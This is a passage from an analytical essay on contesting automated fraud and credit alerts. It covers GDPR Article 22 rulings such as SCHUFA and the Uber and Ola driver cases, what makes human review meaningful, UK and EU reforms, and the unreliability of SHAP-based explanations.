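Even by that standard, a single counterfactual is unreliable. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have been enough, she may notice that hers is already lower. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would never find the mistake. Showing her the record would be simpler and work every time.

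Checking a model for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two such characteristics produce three combinations to check, and five produce 31. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the one that reveals discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose and test several counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. They accept that this removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which was that they were inexpensive and needed no expert.

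### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, objects to technical explanations on different grounds, because they describe how a decision was reached rather than what justifies it. A judge has to justify her judgment with the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects her to describe the brain activity behind it. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification), and a list of feature weights belongs to discovery. Górski argues that a refused borrower should instead receive the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the reasoning from them to the refusal. A bank that cites only a credit agency's score leaves out that reasoning, as a court would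 if it wrote only that an expert had decided.

This would have helped the Michigan claimants, who needed to see how the state got from their employers' wage reports to a finding of fraud. It also gives people an argument to answer, which a chart of weights does not. But someone can write a good justification for a bad decision afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. A bank could then produce a persuasive argument for each false alert, and the argument might have nothing to do with why the model flagged the customer.

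An explanation could then become what Metikoš calls a "procedural sedative". Research on procedural justice shows that people value being heard and receiving reasons even when neither affects the outcome. Metikoš calls this a double-edged sword because a considerate and sensible explanation may persuade someone to accept a decision she should have challenged. He also wants critical outsiders to have as much access to these systems as possible. Górski's justification needs that kind of check, which Idris would have had if he could have entered 190 minutes and seen the score fall.

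### Cost, misuse and what people must already know

Producing this evidence costs money, because the university has to train and maintain 100 models, each of which should meet the same fairness standards as the one it uses, and someone has to read the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that can't support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. The burden also depends on how many people the organisation flags. OCBC's analysts investigate only about 100 cases a week, so they could manage to read a few invoices from each customer. HMRC would have found this much harder because it had thousands of enquiries and too few experienced staff.

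What-if access is also the kind of evidence most useful to evaders. Stewart proposes a limit of 50 queries per person, which would stop anyone from mapping a whole model. But anyone who can vary one input at a time can find a cut-off between €0 and €1,000 to the nearest euro in only ten queries, by halving the range each time. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives query the model. This restriction is sensible, but it brings back the cost of an expert. Organisations can cheat too, by making the model behave better during tests than on real cases, as some carmakers did with emissions.

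Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank wants to lend to anyone who will repay. A university also wants to clear honest students, but a dishonest student can fake a set of drafts. As evidence that can overrule an alert becomes more valuable, people have more reason to forge it, and somebody has to check it.

The proposal also still needs some explanation. Idris could correct the log only because he knew it recorded 11 minutes, and Jun thought of his drafts because he knew the accusation was about who wrote the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues partly accept this by asking organisations to tell people which data they used. But a list of all 280 features in a model like OCBC's would not tell an honest customer which payments needed an innocent explanation. The bank would still have to point out the few that mattered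 before she could know whether to look for an invoice, a payslip or a receipt from the undertaker.

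## When an alert counts as a decision

A bank that doesn't want to identify those payments can reply that its software only flagged the account and an analyst decided to close it. If that is true, the customer usually can't demand to know the logic involved, because courts have tied that right to solely automated decisions. Uber made the same argument in a Dutch court about four drivers it had removed for suspected fraud. The court accepted it in 2021, but an appeal court rejected it for three of the drivers in 2023.

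### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Ending someone's contract or benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities suggested looking at how much the decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the change lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something.

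The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. The authorities tried to prevent this in the same guidelines. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a decision still counts as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

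Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so it applies even if the flagged person never objects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise. Meeting one of these conditions only makes the decision lawful, so a bank with statutory permission to block accounts automatically must still explain the blocks, unless another rule, such as the tipping-off ban, prevents it.

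### A credit score as a decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts that in 2018 an applicant with a negative score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not made a decision, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

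In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender, which didn't know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had not made the decision.

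The same score can therefore count as a decision for one lender's customers but not for another's, depending on how closely each lender follows it. A scoring company has to find out how its clients use its scores before it knows its legal duties to the people it scores.

### Fraud scores and watchlist matches

The ruling applies easily to a company that sells fraud scores. Like SCHUFA's clients, its clients see the score but not the model, and many let software act on the score. The table shows how the test might apply to some invented cases. The last column is an interpretation, and a court might disagree with it.

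| Alert | What happens next | Is it a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's fraud score for people opening a bank account | The bank's software refuses everyone above 90 | Yes, both the score and the refusal |
| The same score | Staff ask for more documents and accept most of the people flagged | Probably not |
| A name match against a sanctions list | Software freezes the account until an employee compares dates of birth | The freeze probably is, if it lasts long enough to matter |
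| A sepsis score | A doctor examines the patient and decides on treatment | No |

Article 22 covers any automated processing, so it makes little difference that a watchlist match, unlike a credit score, doesn't predict anything. It matters more that a person usually put the name on the list. Someone who really is on the list can therefore be said to have faced a human decision, whatever its quality. But nobody has made a decision about a woman who merely shares a listed person's name. If software freezes her account, the match is the only basis for the freeze.

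A bank that builds its own detector, as OCBC did, knows both how it scored the customer and why it closed her account, which mostly removes the worry about a gap in protection. The dispute is then about what the analyst contributed.

An alert can also affect someone before anybody acts on it. In the SyRI case, the claimants argued that sending a risk report to the authorities was an automated decision. According to Biber, the court in The Hague agreed that a report significantly affected the person's private life, though it had no legal effect. The judges did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because they could resolve the case under the right to private life. That leaves room to argue that being listed for two years in a register of suspected fraudsters is a significant effect in itself.

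### The first Uber and Ola judgments

The most detailed rulings on human review come from cases that British and Portuguese drivers brought in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In October 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union sued Uber over drivers it had removed by algorithm. Three were British and a fourth worked in Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Other drivers asked Uber and its competitor Ola for their data, partly to prove that they were employees.

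Ola's software automatically fined drivers for trips it classified as invalid. In one of three cases it decided in March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that these fines affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and colleagues report that the court did not think the drivers had shown a significant effect from Ola's earnings profiles, its detection of irregularities or its allocation of trips.

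The four removed drivers lost on the main point because the court found no solely automated decision, and therefore no right to information about the logic involved. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber said its software only signalled possible fraud, its risk team then investigated, and it removed a driver only if two members of the team agreed. The drivers did not contest this account, so under Dutch civil procedure the court had to treat it as proven.

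The court still ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind their removal, because Uber had never told them what they were supposed to have done. A second request under the ordinary right of access is therefore useful for anyone whose claim under Article 22 might fail.

A separate ruling that became public in April 2021 reached the opposite conclusion and ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. It is weak authority because it was a default judgment, made without Uber's participation. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes Uber's complaint that the judgment was "automatic and not considered".

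### The appeal rulings of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in all three cases. The judgment on removed drivers is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, and the numbers for the judgments on Uber's data and Ola's data end in 796 and 804. WageIndicator's *April 2023* wrongly gives the removal case the number 796. It also describes the human review as symbolic in one paragraph and as meaningful in another. The second description matches the 2021 judgment, which the appeal court overturned for three of the four drivers.

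In the case of the removed drivers, Uber's software, ERAF, used dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, such as a driver cancelling many rides within a short time. The judges considered this profiling because Uber was using drivers' data to assess how reliably they worked. Uber again said that two employees on its risk team in Kraków investigated each signal. Under its internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's output, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

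This time the drivers disputed the account, and Uber could not back it up. Uber had told users in its own privacy statement that it made automated decisions to deactivate people identified as fraudsters. It did not explain how the employees had influenced the result. Its messages to three of the drivers were general and mentioned no specific conduct, and there was no sign that anyone at Uber had spoken to those drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the judges' further objection that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge. Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and before a final decision. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

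The fourth driver lost because the judges found it plausible that a human had really intervened. Uber had told him what he was accused of and interviewed him before removing him, which the drivers did not dispute.

Uber described the same procedure in both courts. The drivers won on appeal because they disputed this account and the judges then expected Uber to produce evidence. It is fair to put that burden on Uber, because a driver in London can't know what happens in an office in Kraków.

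**Fraud probability scores.** Ola scored drivers on how likely they were to be committing fraud. The appeal court ordered it to disclose how it used these scores and its earnings profiles in automated decisions. TaxiPoint, whose account relies heavily on the drivers' side, reports that the scores helped determine which work and fares drivers received. If so, drivers could lose income because of suspicions nobody had raised with them. The judgment therefore supports treating a fraud score as part of a decision when it has automatic consequences, but it does not show that a score is a decision when it only puts someone in an analyst's queue.

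The judges reasoned similarly about Uber's pricing software. One fare matters little, but the software set every fare a driver earned, so together the decisions determined his income. An alert system that delays a customer's payments by an hour might meet the test for the same reason if it does so every day.

Uber and Ola had to tell drivers which factors they had considered and how much weight each had "on an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Drivers also got access to the personal data the companies held about them, but not to the source code or the full formula. In the case on Uber's data, the company had one month from service of the order to comply and faced a penalty if it did not, according to WageIndicator.

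Uber argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud controls. The judges replied that the GDPR's exception for other people's rights applies to copies of personal data, not to information about automated decisions. Dutch law lets a company refuse any access request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect others, but neither company had shown that it needed to withhold everything. Metikoš notes that disclosing only part of the information would have protected their secrets well enough. Since 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has required companies to put such disputes before an authority or a court.

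### The €584,000 penalty

Uber responded to the order by telling the drivers more about its human review. It disclosed nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the penalty was €4,000 a day, so Uber already owed 146 days' worth. The judge refused to suspend or cap it. She said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business and revenue model.

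For a company of Uber's size, €4,000 a day is a small sum. By 2023, the drivers had a judgment and a growing claim for money, but they still didn't have the explanation they had been requesting since 2020.

In 2026 a foundation, WIE International, began a collective case in the Netherlands, arguing that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides which drivers are offered rides. The case does not involve fraud.

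### The 2026 fine for automatic suspensions

The appeal court had ruled on permanent removal. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for temporary suspensions. This is the second-largest GDPR fine yet, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case began in 2020, when the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority on drivers' behalf. The number of complainants eventually reached 171. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and it investigated Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers whenever it detected possible fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.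 It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority says, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low.

The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by letting software decide and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about it in advance. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's summary, refers to a complete absence of human intervention. On the effect of the decisions, the authority reasoned that a driver whose account is blocked can't take rides and so earns nothing from Uber while the block lasts. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

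Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently removed those drivers without human review. It denied ever automating permanent removals, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the authority had not published the number of those drivers either.

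Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, there was no final court ruling in October 2026. Neither side had released the full decision when the fine became public, so outsiders could not tell how the authority had dealt with the contract exception, or whether it thought a short enough suspension would be lawful.

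### Suspending first and reviewing later

If the Dutch courts uphold the fine, an organisation will no longer be able to defend an automatic suspension by showing that a person reviewed it afterwards, because the suspension and the final removal are separate decisions. For example, if a system suspends a driver on Tuesday and a person carefully reviews the case on Thursday, the review may make the removal lawful, but the driver has already gone without work for two days because of a decision no human made.

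Uber's best argument is that the suspensions are brief. Some frauds take minutes, so a platform that waits for an employee to review an alert may lose the money. When a bank pauses a payment for ten minutes to check with the customer, it affects her far less than losing a job would. But suppose a platform's software suspends 1,000 couriers a month, 600 of them wrongly, and staff take two days to review each case. Those 600 couriers together lose 1,200 days of work every month, and each may consider two days without income significant, particularly if the rent is due.

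The same reasoning applies well beyond ride-hailing. A marketplace that freezes a seller's balance, or a benefits office that stops a payment when two databases disagree, takes away income before anyone has looked at the case, as HMRC did with child benefit. Whether such a suspension is *solely* automated would depend on whether staff did more than work through a list that software produced.

An organisation that wants to keep acting quickly can have someone on duty to review alerts before they take effect, which is realistic for a hundred cases a week but not for a hundred thousand. It can make the automatic step smaller, for instance by holding back the fare for one disputed trip while the driver keeps working. Or it can rely on an exception in Article 22(2). A platform that claims its contract makes automatic suspension necessary will have to explain why a smaller step would not have worked.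 Banks are in a stronger position when they hold a suspicious payment, because the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require them to do so from July 2027. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, requires a human to take any decision to suspend a worker's account.

### What makes human review meaningful

The Amsterdam judges' reasons, the 2018 guidelines and the Uber fine together suggest that a reviewer needs the authority to reject an alert, enough time to assess it, and information beyond the alert itself, although the judges did not set out a checklist. The organisation also needs records that prove the reviewer had all three.

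On paper, the two employees in Kraków had some **authority**, because either could have stopped a driver's deactivation by disagreeing. But Uber failed to show that they knew enough to use that power, or that they had ever used it. A junior analyst who needs a manager's signature to dismiss an alert, but not to confirm one, has less authority than the organisation chart suggests.

None of the rulings sets a minimum **time** for reviewing an alert, but dividing the length of a shift by the number of alerts often shows whether an employee had enough. An employee who handles 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which is enough to compare two dates of birth but not to ask a driver why he took a detour and wait for the answer. The decision to fine Uber also requires the review to happen before the alert takes effect.

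The **information** must include something the model did not already use. An analyst who sees only the score and the features behind it can check that the software worked, but she has little reason to disagree with it. Often only the flagged person knows the missing fact, as with Tomasz and the gate where residents collected their food. This seems to be why the interview with the fourth driver mattered so much. Even a bank that can't mention a report to a customer can ask where the money came from.

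**Records of overruled alerts** are the easiest evidence to produce and the easiest to misread. The CJEU relied on the finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases, so one might think that reviewers who nearly always agree with the software are rubber-stamping. But they may agree because the software is nearly always right. A perfect reviewer dismisses exactly the false alerts, so

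share of alerts dismissed = 1 − precision.

OCBC's analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, which would be the right share if about 89% of the customers really were mules. At the example bank, where only 8% of alerts are right, analysts who confirmed 89% would be confirming mostly false alerts. Staff who screened air passengers in 2019 dropped about four in five matches, so they were doing more than approving a list, though this does not show that they dropped the right ones.

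An organisation can test whether its human review is more than symbolic by rechecking a random sample of confirmed alerts, preferably with reviewers who don't know the first result. Suppose staff confirm 950 of 1,000 alerts and dismiss 50. A second team thoroughly investigates a random 100 of the confirmed alerts and finds that 30 were false. That suggests about 285 false alerts among the 950. Even if all 50 dismissals were right, the staff caught only 50 of some 335 false alerts, or 15%. A court that saw these figures would have good grounds for calling the review symbolic, whatever the protocol required.

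The label "human-reviewed" is not enough either, since nearly half of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when staff had played some part.

### What happens when the review is genuine

Under the appeal court's reading, a company that reviews alerts properly does not have to explain the logic involved. Only the fourth driver, whom Uber had treated best, lost his claim to an explanation.

This has some merit, because he already knew what Uber accused him of and had been able to answer it, which is much of the purpose of an explanation. A company that must either explain its software or give people a real hearing also has a reason to provide the hearing. But the GDPR does not guarantee that a reviewer will talk to anyone. An analyst might spend an hour on a customer's file, close her account and tell her nothing, and the bank could still say that it had made no automated decision.

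Metikoš thinks the court read the right too narrowly. Article 15(1)(h) requires disclosure of the logic involved "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which can be read as allowing other automated decisions to qualify too. The judges accepted that the Dutch wording allowed this, but they preferred the narrower meaning they found in the English and French versions. Metikoš replies that those versions are just as ambiguous. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

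The text doesn't settle the question, but the Austrian reading fits the purpose of the right better. A score of 0.87 influences an analyst who starts from it, even if she thinks carefully, and the customer has the same interest in knowing what the score was based on. Lawmakers seem to have reached a similar view, since Article 86 of the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive both cover decisions in which a human took part. However, these laws leave out many people, including most bank customers suspected of fraud.

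### British and European reforms

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds that the UK GDPR recognises, and the old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

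The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful. A British platform could therefore often lawfully suspend a driver automatically and review the case later, as long as it provides the safeguards, although the Dutch authority treats this practice as a breach.

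The Act created a new legal ground, called recognised legitimate interests, which lets organisations use data they need to detect or prevent crime without weighing their interests against the person's. But they can't use that ground for a significant decision made by software alone. A bank that wants its fraud detector to freeze accounts automatically has to rely on another ground, and in most cases it will then have to weigh those interests.

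On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may take automated decisions, replacing people's right not to face them. The three exceptions would stay, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal, and the present wording applies until they do. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act came from a separate proposal in the same package and did not change Article 22.

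The change would help a company in Uber's position. At present, a driver has a good argument that automating a suspension was unnecessary if an employee could have reviewed it first. That argument would fail under the new text, but the company would still have to show that its contract with the driver required the suspension. It would also still have to explain the decision and offer human intervention, and the CJEU's ruling on scores would still apply.

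Another part of the proposal, which could affect flagged people as much, would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The drivers in Amsterdam wanted their data partly to prove that they were employees, and a customer whose bank has closed her account may want hers to prepare a lawsuit. Both could expect the organisation to object that their purpose was not data protection.

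## Whether explanation methods report the real reasons for an alert

The Amsterdam judges wanted drivers to know how much weight each factor had, but nobody can simply look up those weights in a trained model with hundreds of features. The company has to use a second program, usually SHAP, to estimate them from the model's behaviour. If that program gets the reasons wrong, even an honest company will send a false explanation.

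### One alert with two different reasons

Suppose a bank flags a payment only if the customer is both using a new device and sending money abroad. One customer does both, and the rule fires. SHAP divides the credit for the alert between the two features with the Shapley formula, in which the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that every order in which the features could join counts equally. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. With two features, both weights are ½.

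A model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with a comparison customer's value. In the table, 1 means an alert and 0 means no alert.

| Features taken from the flagged customer | Output if the rest come from a customer with neither feature | Output if the rest come from a customer who already uses a new device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| New device only | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign transfer only | 0 | 1 |
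| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the comparison is with the customer who has neither feature, the device gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and so does the transfer. When the comparison is with the customer who already uses a new device, the device gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and the transfer gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1. The rule, the customer and the alert are the same in both calculations, but a letter based on the first would cite both features equally, while a letter based on the second would cite only the transfer.

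In practice, SHAP averages over a comparison group. If 60% of the group use new devices and none send money abroad, SHAP assigns 0.2 to the device and 0.8 to the transfer. These answers are all correct, but the customer can't interpret them without knowing the comparison group. She would learn more from a plain statement that the rule required both conditions.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people apply Shapley values to models in many ways and get very different results. Some versions give credit to features that the model never uses. Defenders of SHAP often cite a theorem that Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that meets certain reasonable conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the differing results make the theorem's guarantee of a unique answer meaningless.

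An explanation program can credit a feature that the model ignores if it fills in unknown features with values from customers who share the known ones. Suppose a rule flags every foreign transfer and ignores devices. One customer in ten sends money abroad, but among customers with new devices it is one in two. For a flagged customer with a new device, learning about the device first raises the expected output from 0.1 to 0.5, while learning about it after the transfer adds nothing, so the device gets the average credit of 0.2. A lender that listed such a feature as a reason for refusing credit would break Regulation B, because its model never considered that feature. The usual version of SHAP avoids this error by filling in unknown features without regard to the known ones, but it then tests the model on combinations that may not exist, such as an 80-year-old with a student account.

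### Unusual compared with whom

The comparison group matters even more for anomaly detectors, because they flag a case for being unlike others. Suppose a detector's score is the gap between an account's monthly income and its spending, so an account with €2,000 coming in and €8,000 going out scores 6,000. Compared with an ordinary account that has €2,000 of each, the whole score is attributed to the flagged account's spending, but compared with an equally ordinary account that has €8,000 of each, it is all attributed to income. Depending on the comparison, the bank could tell the customer either that she spends too much or that she earns too little.

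*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) argues that a program should choose each reference point to suit both the case and the features under examination, which a common version of SHAP does not do. In the example, the program would compare the customer's spending with what people who earn €2,000 usually spend, and her income with what people who spend €8,000 usually earn. Each feature would then get half the credit, which correctly indicates a mismatch between them.

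Another approach is to compare the flagged case with similar ones, as *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does for electricity use. A bank could compare a student's account with other students' accounts. This would probably give her a more useful reason for the alert, but the bank would influence that reason by deciding who counted as similar.

When features depend on each other, Shapley values can identify the wrong one. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) examines pairs of sensors in which only the second gives abnormal readings. In some cases, the chance that a test based on Shapley values wrongly picked the first sensor approached 100% as the abnormality grew. A simpler test, using a single term of the Shapley formula, kept this chance fairly small. The study simulated only two sensors, so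 it shows that the error can happen but not how often it would happen in a bank.

### Accurate models that give different reasons

A bank's choice of model also affects the reasons it gives. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five common models on each of 24 public datasets. Four of the models combine many decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, adds up weighted features. The study kept only the roughly 68% of cases in which all five made the same prediction, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs.

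In 35% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 77% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. Among defendants whom both a tree-based model and logistic regression rated as likely to reoffend, the tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave the most to age.

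SHAP may still have described both models accurately, since two models can reach the same result in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. A bank has to explain only the model it applied, but by choosing that model it influences the reasons its customers receive. The choice may also affect an audit. In census data on income, sex was among the top three features for logistic regression but not for the tree-based model, so an auditor might notice possible discrimination in one and miss it in the other.

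The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central is weaker than it looks. Pairs of tree-based models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, and Thackshanaramana concludes that differences between types of model explain all the disagreement. But the study used the software's default settings, under which the seed normally changes nothing, so it was probably comparing each model with itself. In the same paper, pairs of neural networks, which do depend on the seed, disagreed substantially 34% of the time.

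Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that different explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. This disagreement is harder to excuse because the methods are all describing the same model.

Thackshanaramana suggests checking each case against several models and reporting an explanation with confidence only if their rankings have an average correlation above 0.7. Above that threshold, a further model agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. This is a sensible warning system, but models can agree and all be wrong. A low score also wouldn't excuse a bank from giving an explanation.

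### Tests on money laundering

A payment in a laundering scheme may look ordinary until someone follows the money through several accounts. Na, Park and colleagues argue that SHAP can't express such chains because it divides a detector's score among separate features (*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, 2026). For one cryptocurrency detector, SHAP ranked the transaction's value, the year and the day of the week among the main factors. A high value could mean a rich customer's transfer, a theft or laundering.

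Na and colleagues based this on a single chart and did not measure how often SHAP misses a chain. The chart may also be faithful to the detector. The detector does not explicitly model links between transactions, so it may not have used the chain at all, in which case the fault would be in the model.

One system explains an alert with a path of labels, from a broad type of anomaly down to specific keywords. A panel of 24 professionals rated these explanations higher for clarity and trust than lists of features. But the system selects the path that best matches the transaction and related news, and its formula does not test whether the path affected the score. A path could therefore convince an investigator even if it had little influence on the alert.

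Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested their model's explanations in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*. They used about 5 million simulated transactions, of which 0.1% were laundering, and many of the laundering transactions belonged to known rings. Their detector was a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between accounts. For five laundering transactions from each type of ring, they used a program called GNNExplainer to pick out the other transfers that seemed to influence the model most. They then compared those transfers with the rest of the ring.

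The overlap, meaning the transfers on both lists as a share of those on either, averaged 21.4%. If a ring has ten other transfers and the program lists ten, that means it found three or four of them. The model's attention weights, internal numbers that people sometimes use as a ready-made explanation, scored 10.5%, and random choice scored 1%. The program's overlap was 35% when many accounts paid into one. It was only 8% when money gathered in one account and then scattered, a pattern on which the attention weights did better. For layered chains it was 4%, mainly because three-quarters of the ring lay outside the part of the transaction network available to the model.

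This test measures whether the explanation identified the crime, not whether it described the model, although Shahbazi and colleagues call it a test of faithfulness. If the model had flagged a payment because of its currency, a faithful explanation would name the currency and score zero. The same program averaged only about 12% on their weakest model, so the score probably depends partly on what each model had learned. The test is still useful to an analyst who wants to trace the money, and it suggests that most of the ring will be missing from the explanation.

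### Cards that state an explanation's limits

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a card to each explanation to show which conclusions the reader can safely draw. The explanation's provider would run extra tests on the model and describe the results in plain language.

In one of their examples, a borrower is refused a loan. According to the counterfactual explanation, she would get it if she opened a savings account and put 100 marks in it (the German data predate the euro). According to the card, any higher amount would also work, but only as long as she doesn't open a current account, and a new job or another dependant could change the result. Without the card, she might save the money, change jobs and be surprised by a second refusal. Günther and colleagues prove that if neither the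 suggested change nor the original refusal holds for slightly different applicants, the counterfactual gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

Their other example involves a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and the values in a chart of other patients rise with age. The doctor could be wrong to conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, because in one case the chart rose with age while the patient's own prediction fell. Changing his age also changed the SHAP values of his other features, which the chart for age did not show. To make the card, the program takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age, and plots the largest and smallest effects on the prediction. If the two are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the chart as the effect of age.

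Günther and colleagues say the cards could help providers meet their duties to professional users under Article 13 of the AI Act, and could help a bank or employer write explanations for flagged people under Article 86. Expecting the provider to do this work is reasonable, since a flagged person can't test the model herself. But the provider also writes the card, so a regulator would need to be able to repeat the tests. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users, and the one for SHAP would probably suit a bank analyst better than a customer.

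### Matching methods to legal requirements

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, April 2026) ranks ten explanation methods against the Act. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article demands. In this analysis, Article 86 requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, stable when the input changes slightly, and short, but it need not be complete. The team then scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the team checked them against the research literature and changed every one.

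SHAP scored highest for every article examined, with 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86. Anchors, a rule-finding method, came second with 0.68. Most counterfactual methods scored poorly on stability because they can produce different explanations each time they run.

The ranking depends heavily on SHAP's two top scores of 5, one for identifying the features that matter and one for leaving out the rest. Given Sundararajan and Najmi's findings, those scores are generous for some versions of SHAP. If both fell to 3, SHAP's total for Article 86 would be 0.67, just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the scores. They also caution that a high score does not prove compliance.

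Legal experts who saw actual explanations were less impressed. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues contacted about thirty GDPR specialists, and nine completed a questionnaire. The nine took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of refused loans. All of them saw a SHAP chart of the whole model. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual examples and a pair of if-then rules. Six experts later gave interviews.

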